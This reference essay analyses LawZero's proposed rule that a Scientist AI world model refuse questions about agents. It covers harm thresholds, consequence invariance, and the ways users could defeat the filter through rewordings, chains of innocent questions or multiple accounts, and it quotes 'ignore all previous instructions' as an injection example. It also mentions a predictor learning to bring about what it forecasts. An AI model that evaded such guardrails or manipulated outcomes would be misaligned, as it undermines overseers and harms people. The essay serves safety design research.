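# Whether a World Model Can Usefully Refuse Questions About How Agents Would Behave

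## World models, agents and refused questions

A world model is an AI system that gives probabilities for statements about the world and has no goals of its own. A user enters a sentence such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and gets back a probability, which is 0.05 in the example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*. LawZero, a nonprofit research group in Montreal, is trying to build such a system. In March 2026 its researchers suggested that the public could use one safely if, among other things, the interface refused questions about how people and AI systems would behave. The system could probably still answer many questions in physics, chemistry and medicine. But much of what people want to forecast involves human behaviour in some way. The rule also becomes less clear when a user can ask hundreds of questions instead of one.

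The phrase "world model" has several meanings in AI research. In *Agentic World Modeling*, a survey of more than 400 works, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) find it applied to learned physics in robotics, video generators in computer vision, and text-based simulations of websites and social life. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) distinguishes models used mainly to understand the present from those used mainly to predict what comes next. A system that maps statements to probabilities does some of both, since a statement can be about the present ("this drug binds to that receptor") or the future. Most of the field does not try to exclude people from what a world model represents. Chu and colleagues, for example, include a "social world" of beliefs, goals and norms among the four domains that a world model may cover.

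### Chatbots, world models and agents

Chatbots also use probabilities, so the two kinds of system are easy to confuse. The language model inside a chatbot first learns to continue text by assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). As LawZero points out, this probability measures how likely a string of words is to come next, not how likely a claim is to be true. If somebody flooded the internet with pages asserting that the Earth is flat, a language model that had learned to continue those pages would tend to assert it too. A world model should treat the same pages as evidence about the people who wrote them, and its estimate of the planet's shape should hardly change. To get this behaviour, the developers separate "someone claimed X is true" from "X is true" in the training data, as LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) explains.

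Chatbot developers then add a second stage of training, which rewards replies that people like. LawZero traces flattery to this stage. It also worries that a system rewarded for its effect on the reader may pick up aims that nobody chose, which would be harder to notice than flattery.

An agent is a person, organisation or AI system whose aims and beliefs usefully explain its behaviour. A chess program is an agent within its game and a company is one most of the time, but a falling rock is not. Deciding exactly where to draw the line is a problem in itself. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as a matter of degree with three ingredients: the range of actions open to a system, its tendency to favour some outcomes over others, and its intelligence. LawZero wants a system with a lot of intelligence and very little of the other two. Chu and colleagues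 use the simplest version of the contrast between world models and agents, in which a world model takes a situation and an action and predicts what happens next, while an agent picks the action.

A predictor can be used to build an agent. In a 2026 interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's scientific director, described how. The user lists some possible actions, asks the predictor how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal, and carries out one that scores well. The goal comes from whoever wrote the list and set the target, and the predictor never has one. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that their training method is very unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous tendencies of its own, but they explicitly set aside misuse by people. The interface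 restriction addresses this remaining danger, that someone with bad aims will use an honest system.

### Two questions about a dam

An agent question, such as "Will the operator open the dam gates?", is about what an agent will do, or would do in a described situation. "How high will the lake be if the gates open?" is an outcome question, because it is about what follows if a stated action or event occurs, regardless of whether anyone would choose it. To answer the agent question, a world model needs information about the operator's instructions, her worries about farms downstream and perhaps her record in earlier floods. The outcome question requires the inflow, the width of the gates and the shape of the valley.

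The condition "if the gates open" can be read as evidence or as an intervention. Operators tend to open gates when they expect a flood, so on the first reading, open gates are a reason to raise the estimate of the inflow. That inference depends on the operator's judgement. An outcome question calls for the second reading, in which the gates are set to open, for whatever reason or none, and the model works out what the water does. Statisticians write this as do(gates open), and Bengio and colleagues use the same notation when they ask what would follow from releasing a particular answer. If a world model treated the condition as evidence, its answer about the water would partly reflect the operator's thinking.

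Many ordinary questions mention no agent and still depend on one. "How high will the lake be on Sunday?" is an example. Suppose that the inflow is already certain, that the lake will stand at 208 metres if the gates open and at 212 metres if they stay shut, and that the operator has a 75 per cent chance of opening them. The expected level is then

0.75 × 208 + 0.25 × 212 = 209 metres.

The 75 per cent figure is about the lake, but it includes a prediction about what the operator will do. A world model could avoid making that prediction by giving a conditional answer, with the operator's behaviour as a stated assumption: 208 metres if the gates open, 212 if they do not.

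### Why anyone would refuse agent questions

The agent rule requires a world model's public interface to refuse agent questions. One reason for the rule is that a prediction of what an expert would do can serve as a plan. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of a user who asks what an expert chemist would do, in the user's position, to synthesise LSD. Although the question is phrased as a factual one about a chemist, an accurate answer would be a recipe, because the chemist has the goal of making LSD and the skill to do it. The world model can therefore produce a plan without having any goal of helping the user, since it is predicting someone who plans.

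A rough count shows how much work this saves. A procedure with ten steps and twenty options at each step has 20^10 possible versions, about ten trillion. A user who can only ask whether a complete procedure would succeed has to search among all of them. A user who can ask "would the expert do this next?" needs at most 200 questions, twenty for each step. Real users know some chemistry, and partial results can guide a search, so the true gap is smaller, but the first user still has to come up with a plan that the second user can get from the model.

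Outcome questions can also be dangerous. LawZero discusses a user who enters the statement that doing X, Y and Z will yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The agent rule would allow this because it is an outcome question. LawZero's defence is a guardrail that estimates the harm of an answer or action before the system releases it or carries it out. The guardrail compares the chance of harm if the user gets the answer with the chance if the user does not, and withholds the answer when the difference is too large. A system that blocks the toxin question is therefore applying a harm threshold, which is separate from the agent rule. Either rule could exist without the other.

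The other reason is that users could manipulate the people whose behaviour the world model predicts. Someone who wants a voter to stay at home on election day could draft a thousand messages, ask how likely the voter is to do so after reading each one, and send the most effective. A fraudster could ask which pensioners on a list would pay a fake invoice. Each of these queries is an agent question, and a better world model would make the targeting more accurate. *Thoughts on Human Models*, a 2019 essay by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, makes the related argument that an AI system with accurate models of people is only a small design change away from one that uses those models to manipulate people. They worry about a faulty system acting on its own, whereas a user of a public world model could use the same knowledge to do harm deliberately.

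Demand for such predictions already exists. Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *The GoLaxy Documents* is an archive on GoLaxy, a Chinese company that, according to the institute, harvests data, builds precise profiles of people and spreads AI-driven propaganda. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that the documents show profiles of at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and opinion leaders. GoLaxy denied the claims, and Axios could not independently verify the documents. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that Republican campaigns in the United States openly use Aaru, a company that tries to predict human behaviour. These examples don't establish that the predictions are good, and neither company offers a world model of LawZero's kind. But they suggest that a public system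 that answered questions about agents well would quickly find political customers.

The argument from manipulation is weaker for crude predictions than for fine ones. A model that forecasts how many passengers will board the 8.15 bus contains a rough model of people, but it would be hard to manipulate anyone with it. The danger grows as predictions narrow to how a particular person would respond to a particular message. The agent rule does not distinguish between these cases, so a model following it would refuse a bus company that asks what passengers will do, just as it would refuse a propagandist.

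### Three places to leave agents out

"Keep agents out of the world model" can mean three different things, and most of the dispute over the idea depends on which one a speaker means.

A developer could leave agents out of the training data so that the system never learns about people. *Thoughts on Human Models* suggests that an AI trained in a virtual environment is much less likely to form models of people than one trained on human text and video. It also acknowledges that a system designing a city's mass transit needs some idea of the passengers, and that even abstract puzzles contain some information about the people who set them.

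A developer could instead train the model on everything but try to keep agents out of its internal reasoning, so that no step relies on what somebody wants or believes. Such a system would have to predict Sunday's lake level without estimating the operator's intentions. Inspectors would also struggle to confirm that it had left them out. In LawZero's design, a component called the Explainer writes intermediate statements in plain language, and an inspector could search those for mentions of people. But Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network may hold beliefs that never appear in words.

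The agent rule applies at the public interface and doesn't restrict the system's data or reasoning. The public couldn't ask LawZero's system to predict what people will do, but the system would still make such predictions constantly. Fornasiere and colleagues want it to capture everything "from the motion of particles to human and AI behavior", and Bengio and colleagues expect an honest predictor to model other agents' planning and deception. The guardrail could hardly work without these predictions, since the harm from releasing an answer usually depends on what the user does with it.

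An objection that is strong against one version may not apply to another. "You cannot forecast an epidemic without modelling people" is a serious problem for anyone who wants people out of the data or the reasoning. Against the agent rule, it supports only a complaint about missing answers, because the model of people is still there and can still shape the forecast. Kumar and Garrabrant's worry, by contrast, is partly addressed by training a system without knowledge of people. An interface rule does little to address it, because the knowledge remains inside, where a faulty system could act on it or an employee or thief with direct access could query it.

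### Four tests

How well the agent rule works is likely to vary from field to field, and four tests make the fields comparable.

Dependence on agents is how much the answers people want in a field depend on somebody's choices. In the dam example, the gates alone change the lake's level by four metres, so a forecast for Sunday that ignored the operator would be poor. A forecast of the next eclipse doesn't need to account for anyone's choices.

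Enforceability is whether a filter can reliably tell questions about agents from other questions. "Will the operator open the gates?" is easy to catch, but the answer to "Will water be flowing through the gates at noon?" gives almost the same information, and that question doesn't mention an agent. A filter can fail by letting such rewordings through, or by being so strict that it also refuses a hydrologist who only wants to know about the water.

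Resistance to indirect questions matters even if the filter sorts every single question correctly. An indirect question is a permitted question, or a set of them, whose answers reveal the answer to a refused one. The dam shows how little it can take. A user who may not ask about the operator asks for the expected level on Sunday (209 metres), the level with the gates open (208) and the level with them shut (212). Subtraction and division do the rest:

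(212 − 209) ÷ (212 − 208) = 0.75.

That is the operator's chance of opening the gates, which the interface had refused to give. The interface could also refuse the question about Sunday, but that is the question most people living by the lake would ask.

The last test is usefulness lost, meaning how much less users can learn under the rule than from an unrestricted world model. Conditional answers recover part of this loss, but how much depends on who is asking. The answer "208 metres if you open, 212 if you don't" serves the operator well because she makes the choice. A farmer downstream who is deciding tonight whether to move the cattle gets the same two numbers and still does not know which to plan for.

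## Scientist AI and its plan to refuse questions about agents

Fornasiere and colleagues propose the agent rule in one paragraph near the end of an eight-page overview of Scientist AI, the system that LawZero is building. They concede that people could misuse the system and that access will have to be restricted and regulated. They still think a safe public interface is feasible, and are "optimistic that it may suffice to place only two constraints". Under these constraints, users could query the system only in "fact mode" and could not ask about the behaviour of agents.

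The Scientist AI plan uses a question about an expert chemist and LSD as its example of one that is forbidden. The question begins with "factually", so it is already a request for facts, and only the rule against questions about agents excludes it.

A second copy of Scientist AI would do the filtering. Fornasiere and colleagues describe its job as estimating how likely an answer is to cause harm. That estimate would stop the recipe for LSD, but not a bus company's question about its passengers, which is harmless but still about agents. To enforce the rule against questions about agents, the second copy would also have to judge whether a query asks what an agent will do. Fornasiere and colleagues list questions about agents separately from questions "likely to cause significant harm", which suggests that they didn't mean to refuse only the dangerous ones. If they did, the agent rule would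 add nothing to a harm threshold.

The second copy is also a weak check on the first, because both have the same blind spots if they run the same network.

### What fact mode restricts

Fact mode depends on how LawZero prepares its training data. Ordinary text is a poor guide to what is true, because people write to persuade or entertain, and much of what they write is false. LawZero's remedy, contextualisation, turns each piece of text into a record of who wrote what, where and when. "The Sun revolves around the Earth" is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. Bengio and colleagues reserve a separate factual syntax for direct measurements, the output of executed code, and proven statements. Nearly everything else enters the data as a "communication act", with its source and date attached. Even "Hello!" can enter this way, since it is either true or false that a particular person said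 it. So far they have specified only requirements for contextualisation, not a finished algorithm.

A user in fact mode has to ask questions in the factual syntax. Access to the syntax of communication acts would give the user something close to an ordinary language model. Bengio and colleagues explain that a user could take the opening of a text and ask, for each possible next token, how probable it is that the text continues with that token. The answers would reproduce the probabilities that a chatbot uses to write. Their purpose is to argue that contextualised data loses none of a language model's expressive power. The method also suggests a reason to deny the public access to that syntax, because a patient user could rebuild a system that imitates people, including people with bad aims.

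Fact mode alone may not close this route. "On 3 May the chemist wrote the following" is a claim about the world, and the system could give it a probability like any other. But writing is something an agent does, so the system would refuse the question under the agent rule.

### Learning facts from people who may be wrong

The Predictor is the part of Scientist AI that assigns probabilities to statements; the March overview calls it an estimator. It must be trained to go from "A said x" to a probability that x is true. Whenever a record reports a claim, the claim's truth must be among the possible explanations for the record. In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) give the example of a company that states on a certain date that its product is safe. The data records that the company made the statement, but doesn't establish that the product is safe.

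To answer it, the Predictor needs to know something about companies. Suppose that 70 per cent of such products are safe, and that a company would call its product safe 95 per cent of the time if it were and 80 per cent of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the product is safe, given the company's statement, is

(0.7 × 0.95) ÷ (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.80) = 0.73.

The statement has barely changed the estimated probability that the product is safe. Approval from an independent laboratory that approves 90 per cent of safe products and 10 per cent of unsafe ones would raise it from 0.70 to 0.95.

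All four percentages describe how organisations behave. A system that learns about products from what people write therefore has to model the writers, even if no user asks about them. Bengio and colleagues expect this, and they count people's intentions and beliefs among the things that nobody can observe directly but whose probability the Predictor can infer.

After training, the Predictor takes a statement y and a context x and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x and the training data. The target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability an ideal reasoner would reach by starting with a broad range of causal theories and reweighting them by how well they explain the data. Nobody can compute this exactly, so a neural network approximates it. The network can answer in one step, or the Explainer can propose several sets of intermediate statements for the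 Predictor to evaluate and average over. For Sunday's lake level, the intermediate statements might describe heavy rain upstream and the operator's worry about the farms.

### Training that ignores the effects of answers

A predictor that can influence events can make its own forecasts come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer playing for Brazil in the World Cup, who can predict that Brazil will lose and then throw the game. If developers reward a system whenever its forecasts come true, it could learn to cause the outcomes it predicts.

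LawZero's safeguard is consequence invariance, which means that no training signal may depend on the effects of an answer. The Predictor's score depends on how closely its probabilities match the posterior for a fixed set of data. Developers may not even choose between saved versions of the network by comparing how they performed after release. They can record what happened after an answer was given, but only as ordinary data for a later training run.

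The Predictor still has to learn that its answers have effects. During training, Fornasiere and colleagues would ask it how likely an event would be if it gave a particular answer, and repeat the question for different answers. They acknowledge that getting accurate replies to these hypothetical questions is an open problem.

If all this works, the Predictor has no goal of pleasing its user or keeping anyone safe. LawZero writes that its training produces "neither sycophant nor schemer", but not a saint either. The Predictor would give a poisoner the same accurate answer as a doctor, so protection has to come from the Scaffold, the ordinary code that passes queries to the Predictor and decides what to release.

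### The harm threshold

Before it releases an answer q, the Scaffold asks the Predictor how likely a harmful event H, which the designers have chosen in advance, is with and without the release. Bengio and colleagues compare the two probabilities in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are

logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)),

and the rise in log-odds that the release would cause is

rise = logit Q(H | c, do(release q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold q)).

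The context c contains the user's query and can include earlier ones. As with the dam gates, "do" marks an intervention. If the rise reaches a limit α, the user receives "noprediction" instead of a number.

In LawZero's toxin example, the Predictor gives the user's procedure a 55 per cent chance of working and puts the chance of harm at 30 per cent if the user learns this. LawZero gives no figure for withholding, so suppose it is 1 per cent. Then

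logit(0.30) − logit(0.01) = −0.85 − (−4.60) = 3.75.

Releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42. With α set at an illustrative value of 1, the Scaffold would withhold the answer. If answering the bus company's question raised the chance of harm from 1 per cent to 1.01 per cent, the rise would be 0.01 and the company would get its forecast.

Because the threshold is set in log-odds, it allows only tiny increases in the probability of rare harms. When α is 1, an answer can multiply the odds of harm by at most about 2.7. A one-in-a-million risk can rise to just under three in a million, while a 30 per cent risk can rise to almost 54 per cent. This is sensible if H is a catastrophe that almost never happens, but it seems less so for common harms such as fraud, where an answer could add many victims without reaching the limit.

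The threshold also protects only against harms that the designers included in H. If H covers mass poisoning but not interference in elections, a propagandist who asks which message will keep a voter at home gets an answer. Under the agent rule, the model would refuse that question even if nobody at LawZero had thought about elections. This is probably the best reason to have the agent rule as well as a harm threshold. Bengio and colleagues call the choice of H a very difficult normative question and leave it to the designers.

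### The guardrail has to predict the user

Suppose someone asks whether a strong magnet will open a certain model of safe, which is an outcome question about a magnet and a lock. Most people who ask have locked themselves out, but 2 per cent are burglars, and the answer would raise a burglar's chance of opening somebody's safe from 10 to 60 per cent. If H is the event that the person asking burgles a safe, its probability is 0.2 per cent if the Scaffold withholds the answer and 1.2 per cent if it releases it. That is a rise of 1.80 in log-odds, so a Scaffold with α set to 1 would refuse.

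To assess a request about safes, the guardrail had to estimate who makes such requests, what they want and how they would use the answer. The agent rule would block a user who asked for those estimates. The Scaffold must be able to ask for them, so the rule can apply only to the public interface.

The result also depends less on the number of burglars than one might expect. If only 0.2 per cent of those asking are burglars, the two probabilities fall to 0.02 and 0.12 per cent, but the rise in log-odds is still 1.79 because the answer still makes burglary about six times as likely. Locked-out owners would get no answer however rare burglars were, as long as nobody else asking posed a risk. The result does depend a great deal on how broadly the designers define the harm, H. If they instead defined it as any burglary in the city this year, H would be nearly certain with or without the answer,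 and the rise would be close to zero.

Forecasts raise a similar problem because people react to them. Some online critics have objected that a predictor that ignores its own influence will be less accurate, since people will use its predictions to decide what to do. Bengio and colleagues accept that a forecast can change what it is about. They require a published answer to remain the Predictor's answer after accounting for the effect of publishing it:

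q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)).

Their example is a price forecast, which should still be right after the market has seen it. The dam is another example. Suppose the Scaffold publishes the probability q that the lake will rise above 210 metres, and the operator reads it. She is more likely to open the gates if the forecast is higher, so let the true probability be 0.9 − 0.8q. Publishing 0.9 would lower the true probability to 0.18. The only forecast that stays correct after she reads it is 0.5, since 0.9 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The user asked only about water, but the answer depends on how the operator reacts to the forecast, which the 0.8 in the formula describes.

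Some questions have several consistent answers. A forecast that a bank will probably fail may cause the failure, while a reassuring forecast may prevent it. Bengio and colleagues let the Scaffold choose between such answers by explicit rules that people can audit, such as picking the forecast with the lower predicted harm. That seems reasonable, but it means the system sometimes chooses between two futures by predicting how people will react to each forecast, even when the user didn't ask about people.

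### Many small answers

The guardrail checks one answer at a time. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that answers that are each acceptable may still add up to serious harm. Suppose α is 0.5 and a user asks ten questions, with each answer raising the log-odds of harm by 0.4. Every answer passes, but if the rises add up, the total is 4, enough to raise the chance of harm from 1 per cent to 36 per cent.

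They therefore set a second limit, on the total rise in harm over the whole time the system answers questions. Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a Predictor that exceeds this limit, but it does not establish that a perfectly honest Predictor would stay below the limit. They treat that as a separate condition, which someone has to check or assume for each harm and each way of deploying the system. For misuse, this is the more important condition, because a malicious user wants an honest Predictor.

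One remedy they suggest is to divide the total among the answers, either as a fixed allowance for each or as a budget that runs down. With a total limit of 1 and ten questions, each answer could add 0.1. This is straightforward in a laboratory with one user, but on a public website a user with five accounts has five budgets. If everyone shares a single budget, a few reckless users could use it up. Someone would also have to keep the history of queries, because the Predictor has no memory between them. The agent rule has the same difficulty, since the user who worked out the dam operator's intentions asked three questions that each looked innocent. Refusals can also reveal information, a problem covered in a later section on statistical databases.

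The July paper sets aside adversarial queries, which users design to get round a system's defences, as well as deliberate misuse. Bengio and colleagues expect contextualisation to give some protection, though. If a user pastes in the sentence "ignore all previous instructions", the system treats it as a record that someone wrote those words, rather than as an order to obey. This should help against tricks that work by giving a chatbot orders, but it does little against indirect questions, in which the user gives no orders and asks for honest answers.

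The guardrail also assumes that withholding an answer is safe. Bengio and colleagues note that the threshold needs separate analysis where withholding one is risky. Flood forecasts are such a case, since the farmer below the dam may lose his cattle if he gets no answer. A harm threshold can account for that loss when estimating what happens if the answer is withheld, but the agent rule would refuse the farmer however much he could lose.

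### The agent rule since March 2026

LawZero does not seem to have withdrawn the agent rule, but its later publications do not build on it. In late August 2026, its website still carried the overview by Fornasiere and colleagues, with the rule's wording unchanged. Bengio and colleagues do not include the rule in the July version of their paper. They justify the guardrail on the grounds that releasing the Predictor's answers directly could lead to misuse. LawZero's plain-language account of the system also describes only the harm threshold, as do Lu and Bengio, writing in September.

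LawZero may have dropped the agent rule, or it may have put off the question of public access, which its current plans make plausible. When it published its safety argument in July, LawZero named two uses for Scientist AI, as a guardrail for other AI systems and as a tool for researchers. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reported that the immediate goal is a guardrail that companies can attach to existing models, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still presented it that way in November. Such a guardrail takes its queries from other software, so it has no public users to refuse. It also has to predict what AI agents will do, so the agent rule would defeat its purpose. The rule would matter again if LawZero opened the research tool to the public.

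There is no sign yet that anyone has tested the agent rule. In late November, LawZero's research page listed the March overview but no experiment on the rule. This is weak evidence, because the page also omitted the July paper. Researchers could run some tests without a finished Scientist AI. They could ask an existing language model to sort a few thousand forecasting questions under the rule and measure how often it disagrees with human judges. They could then pay people to try to extract the refused answers through permitted questions.

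### Objections that bear on the rule

Critics have raised many objections to Scientist AI, including that it will fall behind systems that can run their own experiments, and a few bear directly on the agent rule. One critic imagines asking the system how to cure cancer and getting a list of steps that includes building an AI agent to work on the problem. The agent rule might well allow the question because it is about cancer.

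The Predictor could not write such a list, because it only assigns probabilities to statements that others supply. But Scientist AI also has a component that produces ideas, which Fornasiere and colleagues call a generator, and LawZero wants the research tool to suggest hypotheses. If the public could use the generator, the agent rule would lose much of its protection against recipes, because users would no longer have to come up with a dangerous plan themselves before asking whether it would work. Fornasiere and colleagues hold the generator to a lower safety standard because the neutral estimator has to approve what it does. But approving a recipe for its accuracy would not prevent harm, since accurate recipes are the dangerous ones, so the harm threshold would have to stop it. The March overview does not specify whether public users would see the generator's suggestions.

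Another objection, which Bengio and colleagues accept, is that even a perfectly safe predictor could become part of an unsafe agent. The agent rule helps only in some cases, and it is a better defence against manipulation than against weapons. A program can use the predictor to find out which of its possible actions would succeed, and the rule allows these outcome questions as long as success depends on chemistry or engineering. The program could even choose chess moves this way, an objection discussed in a later section. But the rule blocks questions about whether an action would succeed when that depends on how somebody responds, such as whether a pensioner will pay a fraudster.

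Critics also object to LawZero's definition of an agent. One critic argues that anything that acts as though it has goals should count, even if nobody can say what they are. Fornasiere and colleagues use a sliding scale, which is enough for building a system with little agency, but they do not give the cut-off that a refusal rule needs. A filter would have to classify a stock market, a herd of cattle, or a thermostat that has learned its owner's habits as an agent or not.

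Critics also doubt that natural language is precise enough to pose unambiguous questions. Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor should express doubt about a question's meaning as uncertainty, and that a dangerous reading should make the guardrail more likely to withhold an answer. This helps when a question might be about something harmful, but it helps less with the question about water flowing through the gates at noon, whose meaning is clear. The March overview offers only the chemist example as a guide to sorting such cases.

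## Sorting forecasting questions by whether they concern agents

Seeing how the agent rule would treat the questions people bring to a forecaster takes more than one example about a chemist, and ForecastBench has thousands of such questions. It is a public benchmark that scores people and AI systems on events that have not happened yet, so nobody can look up the answers. Karger, Chen and colleagues describe two kinds of questions in *ForecastBench* (2024). Market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, where people bet on events or estimate their chances. A program writes the dataset questions by filling in templates with figures from five sources. ACLED tracks protests and armed conflict, FRED publishes economic statistics, Yahoo! Finance lists share prices, DBnomics supplies readings from French weather stations, and Wikipedia supplies chess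 ratings, among other things.

About half of the valid questions in the 2024 question bank, 3,220 of 6,402, were conflict questions from ACLED. All the sources together supplied 899 on economics and business and 98 on environment and energy. The rounds that forecasters answer have a different mix, because the organisers sample the sources evenly. By August 2026 each round had 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions, according to *The Copier Line* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus. If the dataset questions are still split equally among the five data sources, a round has about 50 questions on conflict and 50 on the weather in France.

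### How well AI systems forecast

AI systems now do about as well on ForecastBench as superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. In 2024 the superforecasters clearly beat the best language model. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, reported the change in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. It found no statistically significant difference between several systems and superforecasters, and a system from the company Cassi AI had passed the superforecasters on market questions for the first time. On the benchmark's index, a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always answers "50 per cent" scores 50. In August Cassi's system scored 76.6 on market questions and the superforecasters scored 75.6.

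The superforecasters made their predictions in a single round in 2024, so the comparison with newer systems is partly an extrapolation. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result, raised this objection in April in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. A contest in which people and machines answered the same questions had a similar result. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin well within chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points.

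Forecasts of elections and wars are largely forecasts of what people will do, so systems this accurate already have much of the ability that the agent rule would keep from the public. But refusing questions about prominent events would withhold very little, because people can read the market price on Polymarket instead. ForecastBench gives its forecasters the market price from ten days before their answers are due. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than that price, and that none did demonstrably better after correcting for the number of tests. A refusal does withhold information when a question has no market, such as whether a particular pensioner will pay a fake invoice.

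Users who turned to conditional answers would be relying on a less proven skill. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

### Three ways to draw the line

A filter could use at least three tests to decide whether a question is about agents. Under a naming test, the interface refuses any question that mentions a person, an organisation or an AI system. Under an action test, it refuses any question whose forecast event is an agent's action. Under a choice test, it refuses any question whose answer would change if people chose differently.

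The table applies these tests to twelve questions from ForecastBench's question bank, some shortened. The selection and verdicts are this reference's own, meant as illustration, and another reader might judge a few of the questions differently.

| Question | Naming test | Action test | Choice test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Abbeville, in France, be warmer on a given later date than today? | allowed | allowed | allowed |
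| Will the average global temperature in 2024 exceed 2023's? | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Will Cavendish bananas fall below half of world banana exports before 2035? | allowed | allowed | refused |
| Will protests in Niger rise by at least 10% in a month? | allowed | refused | refused |
| Will the video game GTA VI get delayed again? | allowed | refused | refused |
| Will the Meissner effect, a sign of superconductivity, be confirmed near room temperature in a certain material? | allowed | refused | refused |
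| Will the share price of HCA, a hospital company, rise? | refused | allowed | refused |
| Will the chess player Sarasadat Khademalsharieh's rating rise by at least 1%? | refused | allowed | refused |
| Will more people have HIV/AIDS in 2037 than in 2017? | refused | allowed | refused |
| Will a politician blame a deepfake for losing a major election? | refused | refused | refused |
| Will the OpenAI board fire Sam Altman again in 2024? | refused | refused | refused |
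| Will American or European regulators approve a certain obesity drug by 2027? | refused | refused | refused |
| **Refused, out of 12** | **6** | **6** | **10** |

The naming test and the action test each exclude six questions, but only three questions are excluded by both. The naming test is the easiest to automate and the least sensible. It excludes the HIV question for mentioning people, though they appear only as patients to be counted. A strict version would also exclude "When will Halley's Comet return?" because it names Halley. Yet the test allows the question about GTA VI, since the wording doesn't mention the company that would delay the game.

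The action test is closest to LawZero's wording, which bars questions about the behaviour of agents. Its weakness is that users can reword a question about an action as one about the resulting state, as with the water flowing through the dam's gates. For example, a user could ask "Will GTA VI be on sale on 1 June?" instead of asking whether the publisher will release it by then. If the filter also refuses questions about states that result from actions, it has to refuse those about the share price and the chess rating too, which brings it close to the choice test.

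The choice test catches these rewordings. Using the Predictor's notation, one could measure how much an answer y depends on people as

D(y) = max Q(y | do(a)) − min Q(y | do(a)),

where a ranges over the things people might plausibly do before the answer is known. For the statement that the lake behind the dam will be above 210 metres on Sunday, the probability is 0 if the gates open and 1 if they stay shut, so D is 1. For next week's temperature in Abbeville, D is close to 0. But someone has to decide what counts as plausible, because a large nuclear war could make this year colder than the last. The period matters too. ForecastBench asks the Abbeville question for dates from a week to ten years ahead, and over ten years what people emit begins to affect the climate. The filter would also have to estimate the effects of many kinds of human behaviour before it could decide whether a question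 involved human behaviour.

The choice test would also leave a forecasting service with little to offer. If the five data sources contribute equally, the action test would remove about a fifth of the dataset questions, mainly the conflict questions from ACLED. The choice test would probably remove about four-fifths, leaving the questions about French weather. The public could then use the world model for physics, chemistry and short-range weather, but hardly at all for economics, politics or public health.

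Some of these losses are smaller than they look. The superconductivity question is about whether tests will confirm an effect because a betting platform needs a public event to settle the bets. A world model doesn't need such an event, so a user could ask "Does this material superconduct at room temperature?", which passes all three tests and is what a physicist wants to know anyway. Similarly, a doctor could ask whether the obesity drug works. But a patient who wants to know when she can buy it needs a forecast of what the regulators will do.

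### Deciding what counts as an agent

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what an agent is, and even if they agreed, we would still have to choose among these tests. The definition used here draws heavily on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called explaining behaviour by aims and beliefs the intentional stance. One could predict a chess program's moves by tracing the electricity through its circuits or studying its code, but it is usually quicker to assume that it wants to win and ask which move would help. On this view, a system is an agent if treating it as one predicts its behaviour well.

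That standard depends partly on the observer. A player who can't read the program's code gains a lot by treating it as an opponent with a plan, while an engineer with a complete record of its calculations gains less. The stance also works to some extent for things that few people would call agents. Biologists can often predict which mutations will spread in a virus by asking what would help it infect more cells.

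Kenton and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, try to replace this judgement with an experiment. Their idea is that an agent acts for reasons, so it should act differently if its actions begin to have different effects. Suppose that engineers build a second barrier behind the dam, so that opening the gates no longer lowers the lake. The operator learns of this and stops opening them. She is an agent because her policy depended on what the gates did. Another dam has a float that opens its gates whenever the water reaches 211 metres. If engineers built a second barrier there too, the float would keep opening the gates to no effect, so it is not an agent. Kenton and colleagues give algorithms that build a causal diagram from such experiments and identify the agents in it, and they prove the algorithms correct under their assumptions.

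The result still depends on what goes into the diagram. An engineer chose to install the float, and she would not have done so if the barrier had already been there. If the diagram includes her decision, the float's behaviour does depend on what the gates achieve, and the gates now look like part of an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises a similar objection. It describes two versions of essentially the same causal model. The algorithm finds an agent in only one of them, because only one includes variables for the mechanisms. The paper instead proposes a continuous measure, based on how well one can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a goal.

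Abel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a system is an agent only relative to a reference frame, so no experiment alone can settle whether it is one. A reference frame is a set of arbitrary commitments that people bring to the question, including where the system ends and its environment begins, and which causal variables to use. On the choice of variables, they adapt a claim from Kenton and colleagues that two reasonable choices can give opposite answers. Frame-dependence could be a problem for a medical user who asks, "Will this infection become resistant?" A single HIV particle does not adjust to anything, but the population of particles in a patient can become resistant when doctors introduce a drug. Whether the question concerns an agent could therefore depend on where someone draws the system's boundary.

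LawZero could avoid most of this by stipulating that only people, organisations and a published list of AI systems count as agents, much as the law decides which bodies count as legal persons. This would be arbitrary in borderline cases but workable. The three tests give different results on seven questions because they differ over how closely a question has to involve agents, not over what an agent is. Everyone accepts that banana growers, shareholders and protesters are agents.

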